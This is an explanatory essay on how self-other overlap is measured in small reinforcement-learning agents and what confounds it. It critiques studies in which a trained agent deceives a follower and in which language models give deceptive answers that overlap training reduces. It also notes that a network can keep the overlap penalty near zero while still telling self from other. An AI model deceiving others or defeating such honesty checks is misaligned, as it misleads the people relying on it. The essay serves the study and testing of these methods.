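# Confounds in Measuring Self-Other Overlap in Small Grid-World Agents

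## What is being claimed when an agent is said to have a proto-self?

Self-other overlap is the similarity between a neural network's internal activity when an event happens to the agent it controls and its activity when the same event happens to a different agent. Neuroscientists have long looked for this kind of overlap in the human brain, mostly in the study of empathy. In artificial agents, it has been studied only recently and in a handful of experiments, some of them in simulated worlds the size of a chessboard. Many mundane things could make the two patterns of activity look alike, so high overlap alone does not show that such an agent has the beginning of a self, or "proto-self".

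### Agents on a grid

A grid world is a simulated environment of discrete cells in which agents move and act in steps. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical one, a coin game in which two agents share an 8-by-8 board with twelve coins, four in each of three colours. At the start, the game assigns each agent a goal colour that the other agent cannot see. Each agent then gets ten turns, and on each turn it moves up, down, left or right, or passes. Stepping on a coin removes it.

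At each step, an agent receives an observation. In the coin game, this is a list of 384 numbers, a few of which mark the positions of the coins, the agent and the other agent. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible move. The reward is a number that the environment gives the agents. Both receive the same reward at the end, which is the square of the number of coins they collected in the first agent's goal colour, plus the square of the number in the second agent's goal colour, minus the square of the number in the colour that was neither agent's goal. For example, if the goals are orange and cyan and the pair collects three orange coins, three cyan coins and one red coin, each agent receives 9 + 9 − 1 = 17.

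Reinforcement learning means adjusting the policy by trial and error so that the agent can expect a larger return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.99 in the coin game, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.90 of its value. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same world, and each has to cope with others whose behaviour may change as they learn.

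The policy is usually a neural network, a stack of layers that each use adjustable weights to turn one list of numbers into another. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input is its activation. In the coin game, the hidden layer, between input and output, has 64 units, so it produces 64 numbers for every observation. The network uses these numbers to compute its move probabilities and an estimate of future return. Overlap concerns the hidden-layer activations, not the moves.

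Suppose the agent stands one cell from an orange coin while the other agent is in the far corner. This is a self observation of the event "about to collect a coin". If the two agents trade places, the result is the matching other observation. The two observations form a swapped pair because they differ only in which agent stands in which cell. Overlap is the measured similarity between the activations for a self observation and those for an other observation.

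### Why anyone looks for overlap

One motive comes from cognitive science, where simulation theory holds that people understand others by running their own decision-making as if they stood in the other's place. *The role of empathy in shared intentionality* uses "theory of mind" for a rival family of accounts, in which people instead attribute thoughts and feelings to others. The usual evidence for simulation is mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another act.

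Engineers have built this idea into artificial agents. In the coin game, each of Raileanu and colleagues' agents ran its own network a second time with the roles exchanged, and searched for the goal that best explained the other agent's moves. These agents earned more than all three kinds of comparison agent that lacked the method. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, started a system from the weights of an agent trained on one grid-world task and trained it to imitate a second agent on another task, with a randomly wandering decoy in view. The system came close to the second agent's performance. Both results suggest that an agent's own network is a useful model of others. But in both cases the designers built in the correspondence between self and other, so neither result is evidence about whether a network would develop it on its own.

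Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for patterns shared between self and other in small networks, using a cooperative game called Frog and Toad. Wyrick reports such patterns when the network's capacity suits the task and the two characters' fortunes depend on each other. The proposed explanation is that a large network can memorise each situation separately, while a smaller one has to reuse features. That is plausible, but a network short of capacity will reuse any feature that works, including features unrelated to self or other. The dissertation nevertheless calls the resulting circuits "empathy-like". *A transdisciplinary framework for empathy research* similarly argues that many otherwise rigorous studies of humans measure physiological mirroring and then report it as empathy.

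The second motive is to make AI systems less deceptive. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, cite brain studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their own distress and other people's, and people with psychopathic traits showed less. They trained three language models to produce similar activations for prompts about "you" and prompts about a burglar named Bob. They then asked each model which room it would recommend to Bob, who was after a valuable object. The rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to about 17% in the smallest model and from 100% to under 10% in the other two. They also tried the method on a pair of small agents.

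The change in behaviour is real, but it is less closely tied to overlap than the headline suggests. In the middle-sized model, the measured difference between self and other activations did not change in one family of layers (0.527 before and after training), and the researchers found the expected drop only when they looked at another family. Kuhn and colleagues call the approach "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it presupposes an accurate way of finding the self and other representations.

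A third line of thought is developmental. *Predictive learning* (Nagai, 2019) describes a robot that watched its own hand movements and those of a human carer. Its vision was poor at first, so it grouped its own movement and the carer's matching movement into a single visual cluster, which it linked to the motor command behind the movement. As its vision sharpened, the cluster split into one for the robot and one for the carer, and both stayed linked to the same command. The correspondence formed only when vision developed in this way. If that carries over to other learners, the limits on an agent's early experience could shape how it comes to represent self and other, and a toy world would be an easy place to test this.

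### Damasio's protoself, and a looser one

The term "proto-self" comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who defines it narrowly as a "coherent collection of neural patterns which map, moment by moment," the physical state of the organism (quoted in Tougaw's 2013 course notes, *Antonio Damasio, The Feeling of What Happens & Self Comes to Mind*). In Damasio's account, the proto-self underlies a core self, which arises when the brain represents how an object is changing the organism, and then an autobiographical self, which needs memory and an anticipated future.

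In *Mental self*, Damasio (2003) hypothesizes that the brain's maps of the body anchor the sense of being one continuous creature because their subject never changes. When a reader looks up from a page and back again, the visual regions map the page, then the room, then the page, while the body-sensing regions "can map nothing but the body". These body maps exist because the brain needs them to keep the organism alive.

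An agent in the coin game has no proto-self. It has no temperature or blood chemistry to keep within bounds, and its own location is marked in a list of 384 numbers in much the same format as a coin's location. Wyrick's game comes slightly closer, with loss of energy standing in for distress.

Writers on AI have therefore stretched the term and related ones in different ways. *Probing for consciousness in machines* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) starts from Damasio's levels and proposes that changes in a game character's hit points or score can count as emotions. However, it tests for self and world models by checking whether a small classifier can decode the agent's position from its activations. The classifier can, but decoding a position is far from showing that the agent maps the state of a body. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* describes the protoself as a "mere processing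 chain that reacts to inputs and stimuli", a standard that every policy network and even a thermostat would meet. *Marti-5* (2025) presents a game-playing model that discovers a "self" in its sensory input, but that input already describes the complete state of the game, including the agent.

Even in its strict sense, "proto-self" means less than the word suggests. The philosophical essay *Core-self and affective-self* objects that representing the whole body may explain how a creature is aware of itself as an object in the world, but not how it is aware of itself as the one having the experience. The essay adds that a camera could have a first-person perspective in the purely geometrical sense. Many grid-world agents receive a view centred on their own cell, so they have this geometrical perspective by construction.

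For a toy agent, "proto-self" can sensibly mean only a rudimentary representation of the agent as distinct from the rest of its world. That distinction requires something in the network to differ between the agent and everyone else, whereas overlap is high when little differs. If a layer gave identical activations for both halves of every swapped pair, no later layer that relied on it alone could recover which agent was which. Nagai's robot was in roughly that position before its vision sharpened. We would therefore also expect very high overlap from an agent with no self-representation. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for a version of this problem by testing whether their retrained language models could still say where Bob believed an object to be when Bob had seen it somewhere else. Two of the three models made no mistakes, and the largest was right 95.2% of the time.

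### Four claims of rising strength

A shared self-other code is an internal variable that stands for the same state in self and other and that the agent's behaviour depends on. Those are two conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Taking them separately gives four claims that a report of overlap might be making:

1. The similarity claim: activations for self observations and other observations are alike.
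2. The shared-code claim: they are alike because one internal variable stands for the same state in self and other.
3. The use claim: the agent's behaviour depends on that variable.
4. The selfhood claim: the variable belongs to a representation of the agent as itself.

The similarity claim establishes little, as a small invented example shows. In this example, a 5 by 5 grid has walls in its 16 border cells and one coin and two agents inside. The observation has separate entries for walls, the coin, the agent itself and the other agent, so it contains 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19 ones and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the two agents moves only their two marks, leaving 17 of the 19 ones in place. The cosine similarity between the two observations, which would be 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is therefore 17/19, or about 0.895. A layer that only copied its input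 would show that much overlap before any learning.

Suppose the layer has one extra unit that switches on whenever either agent is beside the coin, and that one of them is beside it in each observation. Both vectors then gain a one in the same place, and the similarity rises to 18/20, or 0.900. The shared-code claim is about this kind of variable, but the similarity in a network that has it is only about 0.005 higher than in a network that doesn't.

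The remaining steps can fail too. The use claim is false if no later layer uses the extra unit. It is true if switching the unit on makes the agent stand still, but even then nothing in the unit marks which of the two agents is making the decision.

There is little direct evidence on that last gap. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, trained a small network to predict a signal that its own output could partly alter. Ye reports that the network's predictions fully compensated for its own actions, but a simple readout of its internal state detected "I acted recently" in only 12.3% of the cases where it applied, even after training that pushed the network to record it. The gap is narrower than Ye's summary suggests, because in a related version of the experiment the state "I am acting now" was readable about 95% of the time. The experiment also had no second agent and no reward. It gives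 some reason to think that a network can use information about itself without holding it as a readable state, but it would be rash to conclude more from it.

The inference from similarity to a shared code has been studied much more in human pain. Brain scans had shown for years that feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain activate some of the same regions, and many researchers took this as evidence of a shared representation. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, applied painful heat to 28 people and showed them pictures of injured hands and feet. One fine-grained pattern of brain activity separated high from low pain in the participants' own bodies with 100% accuracy, and another did so for the pain they saw, but each pattern performed at chance on the other kind of pain.

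This does not settle the question, because heat on the skin and a photograph are very different stimuli, and that difference alone could explain why the patterns differ. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, used electric shocks for both self and other, told participants that the experimenter was receiving them too, and balanced what appeared on the screen. Their classifier was worse at distinguishing self from other in people who say they feel pain when they see someone else in pain. Self and other may therefore overlap more in some people than in others. Li and colleagues also mention a possibility that other researchers have raised, that the shared activity reflects general arousal or unpleasantness rather than pain.

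### Four suspects

Arousal is a confound in that debate. For small agents, a confound is any factor other than a shared self-other code that can change the measured overlap.

Self-other overlap has four main suspected confounds. Shared visual features raise overlap because the two observations contain the same walls and coins, whichever agent the event concerns. Symmetric observations and position coding can raise it when swapping the agents leaves the task or the distribution of inputs unchanged, or when the input encodes both agents' positions in a way that makes them look alike. Rewards can raise it because a network that estimates its return may represent two situations with equal returns similarly, and in the coin game both agents receive the same reward from a coin, whichever of them picks it up. Chosen actions can raise it because two observations that call for the same move tend to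 produce similar activations in the layers near the output.

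## How is overlap measured, and what have small-agent experiments found?

To measure overlap, a researcher has to choose which observations to pair, which layer of the network to read and which formula to apply. Each choice can change the result, in one case below from 0.99 to −1 for the same two activations.

### A running example

An invented example world has a floor of 5 by 5 cells inside a ring of 24 wall cells, 49 cells in all, with one piece of food and two agents on the floor. The agent under study receives this world as four 7-by-7 planes of ones and zeros, one each for the walls, the food, itself and the other agent, so its network's input is a list of 4 × 49 = 196 numbers. A similar format appears in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), where two agents cross a 64-by-64 grid world and each receives separate frames for its own position,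 the other agent's position and the boundary it has to reach.

The floor's rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 5, and the food is in row 2, column 2. In the self observation, the agent is in row 2, column 3, beside the food, and the other agent is far away in row 5, column 5. In the other observation, the two agents have traded places. These observations form a swapped pair for the event "an agent is beside the food", and they differ only in the self plane and the other plane.

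### Cosine similarity and squared distance

Call the two activations a and b, each a list of n numbers. Their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. Only direction counts. If b is exactly twice a, the similarity is 1, although every unit responds twice as strongly to one observation as to the other. A network that used the strength of its response to encode, say, how close an agent is to the food would lose that information in this measure.

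The mean squared distance does register strength:

d(a, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Mean squared distance between activations gets smaller as overlap increases, so researchers who use it put a minus sign in front. Its weakness is that it has no natural scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights and biases that feed a layer of these units, and halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the network's outputs unchanged but quadruples the mean squared distance in that layer. Two agents can therefore behave identically in every situation and differ fourfold in measured overlap. A distance of 0.1 is hard to interpret without comparing it with the typical distance between activations in the same layer.

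That change doesn't affect cosine similarity, but rescaling a single unit does. For example, in an invented layer of two units with activations a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), the similarity is 0.71. If the first unit is made ten times as active and its outgoing weights a tenth as large, the agent behaves the same, but the activations become (10, 1) and (10, 0), and their similarity rises to 0.995.

### Why centring changes the answer

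Part of a layer's activation usually hardly varies from one observation to the next. Biases contribute to it, and so does the fact that a ReLU unit never produces a negative number, which keeps its average above zero. Write this constant part as c, so that a = c + u and b = c + v, where u and v are the parts that respond to the particular observation. Suppose that u and v both have length s and stand at right angles to c and to each other. Then

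cos(a, b) = ‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + s²)

The responsive parts have nothing in common, so the similarity would be 0 without the constant part. It is 0.90 when the constant part is three times as long as s, and 0.99 when it is ten times as long.

A layer with no bias still has a milder form of this problem. If the inputs to a large layer of ReLU units are independent random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, two unrelated activation vectors have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/π, or 0.32.

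The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting an average activation μ from both a and b before computing the cosine. The result depends on which observations are averaged. For example, if three units have activations a = (10, 1, 0) and b = (10, 0, 1), the uncentred similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. If the average comes from a large set of observations in which the second and third units are nearly always inactive, μ is close to (10, 0, 0) and the similarity is about 0. If the average comes from a and b alone, μ is (10, 0.5, 0.5), the centred activations are exact opposites, and the similarity is −1. Averaging only the two activations being compared gives −1 whenever they differ, so the result doesn't show how similar they are.

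Subtracting separate averages from the self and other activations can erase a layer's distinction between the agent and its neighbour. Suppose that every activation for an other observation equals the matching self activation plus one fixed vector, which in effect marks the observation as concerning the other agent and is the layer's only distinction between the two. Subtracting separate averages removes this vector, so every pair has a similarity of 1. Subtracting a single average over both kinds of observation keeps it.

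### Comparing whole sets of events

Another approach compares the similarities between events. Each of m events has a self observation and an other observation. The representational similarity matrix for the self observations is an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity between the activations for events i and j. The other observations give a second matrix. If the two matrices match, the network's activations have the same pattern of similarities between events whichever agent the events concern.

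Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is a standard way to compare two such tables. Let K be the table of dot products between self activations, after subtracting the average self activation, and let L be the same for the other activations. The linear version is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Overlap here is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each read as one long list. A value of 1 means the tables are identical up to overall scale.

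CKA subtracts the average of the self activations and the average of the other activations separately, so a constant offset that marks "other" has no effect on it. It also does not depend on which units carry the pattern. For example, in a layer of 64 units, self observations might activate only the first 32 and other observations only the last 32, with the same pattern in each half. The uncentred cosine similarity of every self-other pair would be 0, but CKA would be 1. No unit would respond to both agents, so a CKA of 1 cannot by itself establish a shared self-other code.

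Small samples inflate the measure as well. For two sets of activations made of independent random noise, linear CKA is roughly n/(n + m), where n is the number of units and m the number of events. With 64 units, that is 0.76 for 20 events and 0.06 for 1,000. An unbiased version of the formula corrects for this. The dot products can also be replaced with a nonlinear measure of closeness, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared different models that played games with one another and found that more similar models reached more cooperative outcomes. The choice between versions made almost no difference to this result. One set of estimates for the effect was 0.29 with linear CKA, 0.29 with the RBF kernel and 0.28 with the unbiased RBF version. However, the study measured similarity between two models, while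 self-other overlap is measured within one.

### The choice of layer and of pairs

In a grid-world agent, the first layer works directly on the input, so its activations keep much of any similarity between the two inputs in a pair. The last layer has to produce different outputs when those inputs call for different moves. A single overlap value for the whole network doesn't show which layers the overlap comes from.

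The language-model experiments by Carauleanu and colleagues give a sense of how much this can matter. In Gemma-2-27B, their middle-sized model, the measured effect of retraining differed between two types of layers, and their measurements were already far apart beforehand. Before retraining, the average squared difference between self and other activations was 11 in the attention layers, which combine information across the text. This was about 21 times the figure for the MLP layers, which process each piece of text separately. Retraining lowered the attention figure to 7.67.

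The amount of overlap that training adds is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. In a workshop version of the work, Carauleanu and colleagues trained their smallest model to give similar outputs to self and other prompts. The internal squared difference fell by more than half, from 0.1073 to 0.0476, and deceptive answers fell to 15.9%. In the later version, they trained the activations of one attention layer directly. The squared difference fell by only about a quarter, from 0.107 to 0.078, but deceptive answers fell to almost the same level. The comparison is loose because the model was more deceptive before training in the workshop version, and the two versions averaged over different layers.

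Choosing which pairs of observations to compare needs at least as much care as choosing layers. In the game Clean Up in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent sees a window centred on itself. In Commons Harvest, the window also turns with the direction the agent faces. This lets the designers apply one network to any agent's observation, but it can confound a study of overlap. If a researcher records what the second agent sees beside some food and feeds it into the first agent's network as the "other" observation, nothing in the input shows that it came from a different agent. When the surroundings match those in the self observation, the two inputs are identical, so the overlap is perfect by construction.

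A fair pair would show the first agent, from its own position, that the second agent is beside the food. But a limited view can bias even this comparison in the opposite direction. When the windows in that study measure 15 by 15 cells, much of what surrounds the second agent is outside the first agent's view. The first agent then has less information about the other's event than about its own, which alone can make overlap low.

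### The 2023 grid-world experiments

In 2023, Carauleanu gave a talk at the AI Safety Europe Retreat on small reinforcement-learning agents and the "perception-action mechanism", a proposed mechanism in which perceiving another's state activates the observer's own representation of that state. Carauleanu presented evidence that such a mechanism had emerged in trained agents, and a way to induce it. One person who replied to the talk described the agents' worlds as 3-by-3 grids and wanted to see interventions on the network.

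Carauleanu's written summary of the talk doesn't include overlap values, the number of agents, a description of the network or a comparison with an untrained baseline, so the claim that the mechanism emerged is hard to assess. In a grid of nine cells, any two observations are likely to have a lot in common, and even a network with random weights would preserve some of that similarity in its activations.

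A critic of the talk raised a deeper objection, that ordinary training should remove this kind of overlap. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 when it is about to eat a cookie and, because its representations overlap, a reward of 2 when someone else is about to eat one. The other's cookie in fact brings the agent nothing. A standard learning rule moves each estimate part of the way towards the reward that arrives:

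V ← V + α(R − V)

With R = 0 and an illustrative learning rate α of 0.5, the estimate for the other's cookie falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Training thus corrects the overlap as an error. Carauleanu accepted that this pressure exists but expected other incentives to partly offset it, as they seem to in humans.

The argument is sound for estimated reward, but it doesn't directly apply to hidden activations. The last set of weights can learn to assign the two situations different values while the earlier layers still produce similar patterns. But the argument is a reason to measure overlap at several points in training, since the overlap found in a half-trained agent may not last.

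### The 2024 physical-deception experiment

The better-documented experiment is in the 2024 paper, which is more widely quoted for its language-model results. Carauleanu and colleagues describe the experiment on the website of their organisation, AE Studio, as a "Grid-World" in which agents tell each other where to find items. In the paper, however, the two agents move on a continuous plane, the network outputs a velocity, and the agents exchange no messages.

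The plane contains a goal landmark and a fake one. Only the blue agent's input identifies the goal, so the red agent learns to follow the blue one. If the red agent reaches the fake landmark, it is trapped. Each agent receives the other's position only within a certain radius. The blue agent's network takes in ten numbers: six for the relative positions of the goal and the two landmarks, two for the relative position of the red agent, and two that indicate whether the red agent has reached the fake landmark. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each.

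Carauleanu and colleagues trained two versions of the agent for 40,000 episodes each. The honest version earned reward for being near the goal. The deceptive version also earned reward when the red agent was near the fake landmark. It learned to go to the fake landmark first, with the red agent behind it, and then to the goal.

For the self activation, the researchers used an observation in which the red agent was out of range, which sets its two position numbers to zero. For the other activation, they changed those numbers so that the red agent appeared to be within range. They defined overlap as the negative mean squared distance between the two activations, calculated across both hidden layers together. Mean overlap separated the honest agent, which scored higher, from the deceptive one with 94% accuracy when averaged over 100 to 500 episodes per random seed and 100% accuracy with 500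 or more.

The researchers then retrained the deceptive agent for 10,000 episodes with an added penalty on the distance between self and other activations, and its movements came to resemble those of the honest agent. They counted an action as deceptive if the red agent was in range, the blue agent was moving towards the fake landmark at more than a set speed, and the goal lay in a sufficiently different direction. The retrained agent took fewer deceptive actions than the original deceptive agent for most of the thresholds tested.

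### What the perfect separation rests on

The two observations in this experiment both show the blue agent, once with no other agent in range and once with the red agent in range, rather than the same event happening to two different agents. Eight of the ten input numbers are identical, and the other two give the red agent's position. The overlap score therefore measures how little the hidden layers respond to that position.

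Let r be the red agent's relative position and W the block of first-layer weights that multiplies it. The input to the first hidden layer is some vector z in the self case and z + Wr in the other case. If W is zero, the activations in both layers are identical across the two cases, so a network that never uses information about the other agent gets the highest possible overlap, 0.

The honest agent has little need for the red agent's position, since it earns its reward by going to the goal whether or not the red agent follows. The deceptive agent needs the position to tell whether its lure is working. For that reason alone, we would expect lower overlap in the deceptive agent, even if neither network represented a self. The same reasoning would apply if the red agent were a rolling ball and the blue agent earned reward for steering it into a hole.

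The observations use two zeros to show that the red agent is out of range, but two zeros are also the relative position of a red agent standing exactly on top of the blue one. A red agent placed close by therefore changes the input less than one near the edge of the radius, and will tend to produce a higher overlap. The paper does not specify where in the radius the researchers placed the red agent.

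The two agents may also have been measured in different situations. The honest agent's follower tends to stay close, while the deceptive agent leaves its follower trapped and moves away. If the researchers took self observations only when the red agent was out of range, as they did in retraining, the two agents' averages came from different kinds of situations. Running both networks on the same fixed set of observations would remove this problem.

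The figure of 100% is also weaker evidence than it seems. For the longest runs, the paper lists 1,500 random seeds. Training each version took 80 minutes, so training 1,500 of both on the single computer described in the paper would have taken about 4,000 hours. The seeds are almost certainly different random starting positions for the same two networks. In that case, the result shows that the difference between those two networks is stable, but it provides very little evidence about honest and deceptive agents in general. Any stable measurement would have a 50% chance of ranking two networks in the predicted order by luck. With five separately trained agents of each kind, the chance of a perfect separation in the predicted direction by luck would be 1 in 252.

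The paper reports classification accuracy for these agents but no overlap values. It has no untrained baseline, so it can't show whether honest training raised overlap, deceptive training lowered it, or both. The baseline matters because the honest agent's reward creates no strong pressure to erase its random initial weights. The researchers also did not move a landmark in the input by a comparable amount, which would have tested whether the effect is specific to the other agent.

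The retraining result is stronger evidence, because the experiment changes the activations and measures the effect on behaviour. But it has a simple explanation too. The penalty makes the hidden layers respond to a red agent in range as if it were absent. A second term in the loss keeps the agent's velocity close to what the original deceptive agent would have chosen on the same observation. If that observation is the one with the red agent out of range, this term trains the agent to go to the goal, as the deceptive agent typically does there. The retrained agent would then go to the goal whether or not the red agent is in range, which would make it look honest.

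### Replies, and newer studies

Vaiana, a co-author of the 2024 paper, responded online to the criticism that the team had not compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers. Vaiana agreed that they probably should in future, but argued that the unmodified model was the right control for testing whether the method works at all. That is reasonable for a first demonstration in language models, but it leaves open whether the overlap penalty does anything that a different penalty would not.

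Vaiana also wrote that it is easy to train toy models in which the overlap loss is close to zero but the model can still tell self from other, and that the team had done so. A network can do this by amplifying a very small difference in activations. If the activations for a self-other pair differ by 0.01 in one of 128 units and are otherwise identical, the mean squared distance is below one in a million, but an outgoing weight of 100 turns that difference into a change of 1 in the output. A network can also treat self and other alike on the pairs used in training but differently on observations outside training.

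Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the physical-deception result. Grid-world studies from 2025 and 2026 that measure overlap on matched pairs are also hard to find. Wyrick comes closest, with an index based on how individual neurons respond when either character is in distress. Kuhn and colleagues did not compare activations.

*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) uses the same formulas for a different purpose. It looks for groups of units that stay consistent as a robot moves from one behaviour to another, and treats the most persistent groups as self-like. It computes the cosine similarity between each pair of units across many states, ignores the sign and groups the units with high values. Because the formula doesn't subtract the average, two units that are always strongly active would score close to 1 even if their fluctuations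 were unrelated. This is the constant-component problem again, but between units. The comparison also involves no other agent, so it measures stability within the robot's control network and doesn't measure self-other overlap.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained two agents that each saw only a private state and had to coordinate through a seven-symbol channel in episodes of ten steps. They did not use similarity scores. The agents' messages mainly encoded the sender's own state. When the environment echoed an agent's message back to it, the agents also learned to detect when the returned message differed from the one they had meant to send.

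The designers had supplied the echo, so Wu and Xiao added controls to measure how much of this the agents had learned. One control used an echo from a different episode, which kept its statistics but broke its connection to what the agent had just sent. Another delivered both agents' messages unlabeled and in random order, so that no input slot meant "self".

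## Could shared visual features produce the overlap?

Shared visual features could produce the overlap, and in a small grid world they may produce most of it, even in a network with random weights. Training can also produce units that respond to a feature both agents share, which plausibly explains the mirror-like units that Wyrick reported in the Frog and Toad game.

### Counting shared cells

In the running example, every observation has 27 ones among its 196 numbers: 24 for the walls and one each for the food, the agent itself and the other agent. The cosine similarity of two observations is therefore the number of ones they share, divided by 27.

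A swapped pair shares all but the two agents' marks, so its similarity is 25/27, or 0.93. An unrelated pair, in which the food and both agents are all in different cells, shares only the walls, but its similarity is still 24/27, or 0.89.

At the level of the input, the small gap between those figures comes entirely from the food being in the same cell in both observations, not from either agent being beside it. Suppose the food stays in row 2, column 2, but the agent moves to row 4, column 1 and the other agent to row 1, column 4. Neither agent is now beside the food, but this observation still shares 25 ones with the original self observation, as many as the swapped one does.

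The walls never move, so the agent would lose no information without them. But removing them lowers the similarity of the swapped pair from 0.93 to 0.33, and that of the unrelated pair from 0.89 to 0. Enlarging the floor to 10 by 10 cells, which requires 44 wall cells, raises the two figures to 0.96 and 0.94. Two researchers could therefore report different overlap for the same kind of agent because one of them built a bigger room.

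The similarity also depends on the arbitrary numbers used to encode objects. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a grid world with a 3-by-7-by-5 input. As in the running example, one plane marks the agent and another marks other agents. The remaining plane uses the integers 1 to 3 for different kinds of object. Suppose an observation in this format contains one object and two agents, and the agents trade places. If the object is coded as 1, the similarity is 1/3. If the same object is coded as 3, it contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to the dot product, and the similarity rises to 9/11, or 0.82.

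A designer could also put both agents in a single plane, with a one in each cell that contains an agent. The two inputs of a swapped pair would then be identical, so any network, trained or not, would produce the same activations for both in every layer. Overlap would be perfect because the input doesn't record which agent is which.

All of this assumes that the agent receives a fixed map rather than a window centred on itself. One version of the games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* uses a window large enough to hold the whole map from any position. In the running example, such a window would shift by three rows and two columns when the agents traded places. Only two of the 24 wall cells would line up with earlier wall cells. The agent's own mark is always in the centre, so 3 of the 27 ones would be shared, giving a similarity of 0.11 instead of 0.93. If the agents had stood in the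 same row, two columns apart, ten wall cells would have lined up.

With a view of this kind, how much two agents both see depends on where they are. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, measured a related quantity, the share of the visible area that two agents both see. In battles from the video game StarCraft, this share differed between scenarios and changed during a battle. An overlap score averaged over whole episodes could also pick up this kind of variation.

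### What random weights do to these numbers

So far this concerns only the input. To see what happens inside an untrained network, take a very wide first layer of ReLU units, each connected to every input number by a random weight, with no biases. Unit i has a list of weights wᵢ, and its activation for input x is max(0, wᵢ · x). The dot product between the activations for inputs x and y is the sum over all units of

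max(0, wᵢ · x) · max(0, wᵢ · y)

In a wide enough layer, dividing this sum by the number of units gives the average over all possible weight vectors. To calculate this average, we only need the part of each weight vector that lies in the plane containing x and y, because the rest doesn't affect wᵢ · x or wᵢ · y. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, that part is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane.

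Let θ be the angle between x and y, and φ the angle between x and the arrow. The unit's input is then proportional to cos φ for x and to cos(φ − θ) for y. Both are positive only if φ is between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of width π − θ. Outside that arc at least one activation is zero and the product vanishes. Inside it, the integral of the product is

∫ cos φ · cos(φ − θ) dφ = ½ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

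For two identical inputs θ is 0, and the integral is π/2. Dividing the first result by the second gives the cosine similarity of the activations:

overlap = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

This is the arc-cosine formula, which Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived for an infinitely wide layer. They also showed how to extend it to deeper networks: the angle between the activations in one layer becomes the θ for the next. For the running example, the formula gives these values:

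| Pair of observations | Input | First layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped, with walls | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Unrelated, with walls | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Swapped, without walls | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unrelated, without walls | 0 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

A researcher who measured an overlap of 0.93 in the first layer of a trained agent would therefore have found the same overlap that this layer shows before any learning. In the bottom row, two inputs with nothing in common reach a similarity of 0.60 after three layers, because ReLU units create similarity that builds up from layer to layer. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017) proved in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* that the similarity between any two inputs approaches 1 as random networks of this type get deeper.

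The derivation also predicts how many units will look like mirror neurons. The fraction of units active for both inputs is (π − θ)/2π. For the swapped pair with walls, that is 44% of the layer. Another 6% are active only for the self observation, and 6% only for the other observation. So even without any training, nearly nine in ten of the units that respond when the agent is beside the food also respond when the other agent is beside it.

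Real layers differ from this idealised one in several ways, but the differences mostly don't help. Tsuchida and colleagues compared the formula with samples from layers of 1,000 units and found a close match. A layer of 64 units would scatter more widely around the same values. They also showed that the weights don't have to come from a normal distribution, as long as a few numbers don't dominate the input. The input without walls fits that condition less well because it has only three ones, but the error is small. If the weights are drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, the exact value for the unrelated pair is 0.33 instead of 0.32.

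Adding biases raises the overlap. A random bias drawn in the same way as the weights has the same effect as an extra input that is always one, so it is equivalent to one more wall cell. Without walls, biases raise the first-layer overlap from 0.50 to 0.61 for the swapped pair and from 0.32 to 0.45 for the unrelated pair.

Centring, which subtracts the layer's average activation over all placements of the food and the agents, removes most of the walls' contribution. It lowers the similarity of the swapped pair from 0.93 to about 0.29 and that of the unrelated pair from 0.90 to about −0.04. The food, rather than the matching event, accounts for all of the swapped pair's remaining similarity, since the pair in which the food stays in place and neither agent is beside it in the second observation also scores 0.29.

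The problem is worse for CKA, which compares whole tables of similarities and can be 1 before any training. Swapping the agents exchanges the contents of the self plane and the other plane in every observation. Any two events therefore share as many ones after the swap as before, so the table of input similarities is the same for self observations and other observations. In a very wide random layer, similarities between activations depend only on similarities between inputs, so the layer's two tables are also identical, which gives a CKA of 1.

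### Untrained networks outside grid worlds

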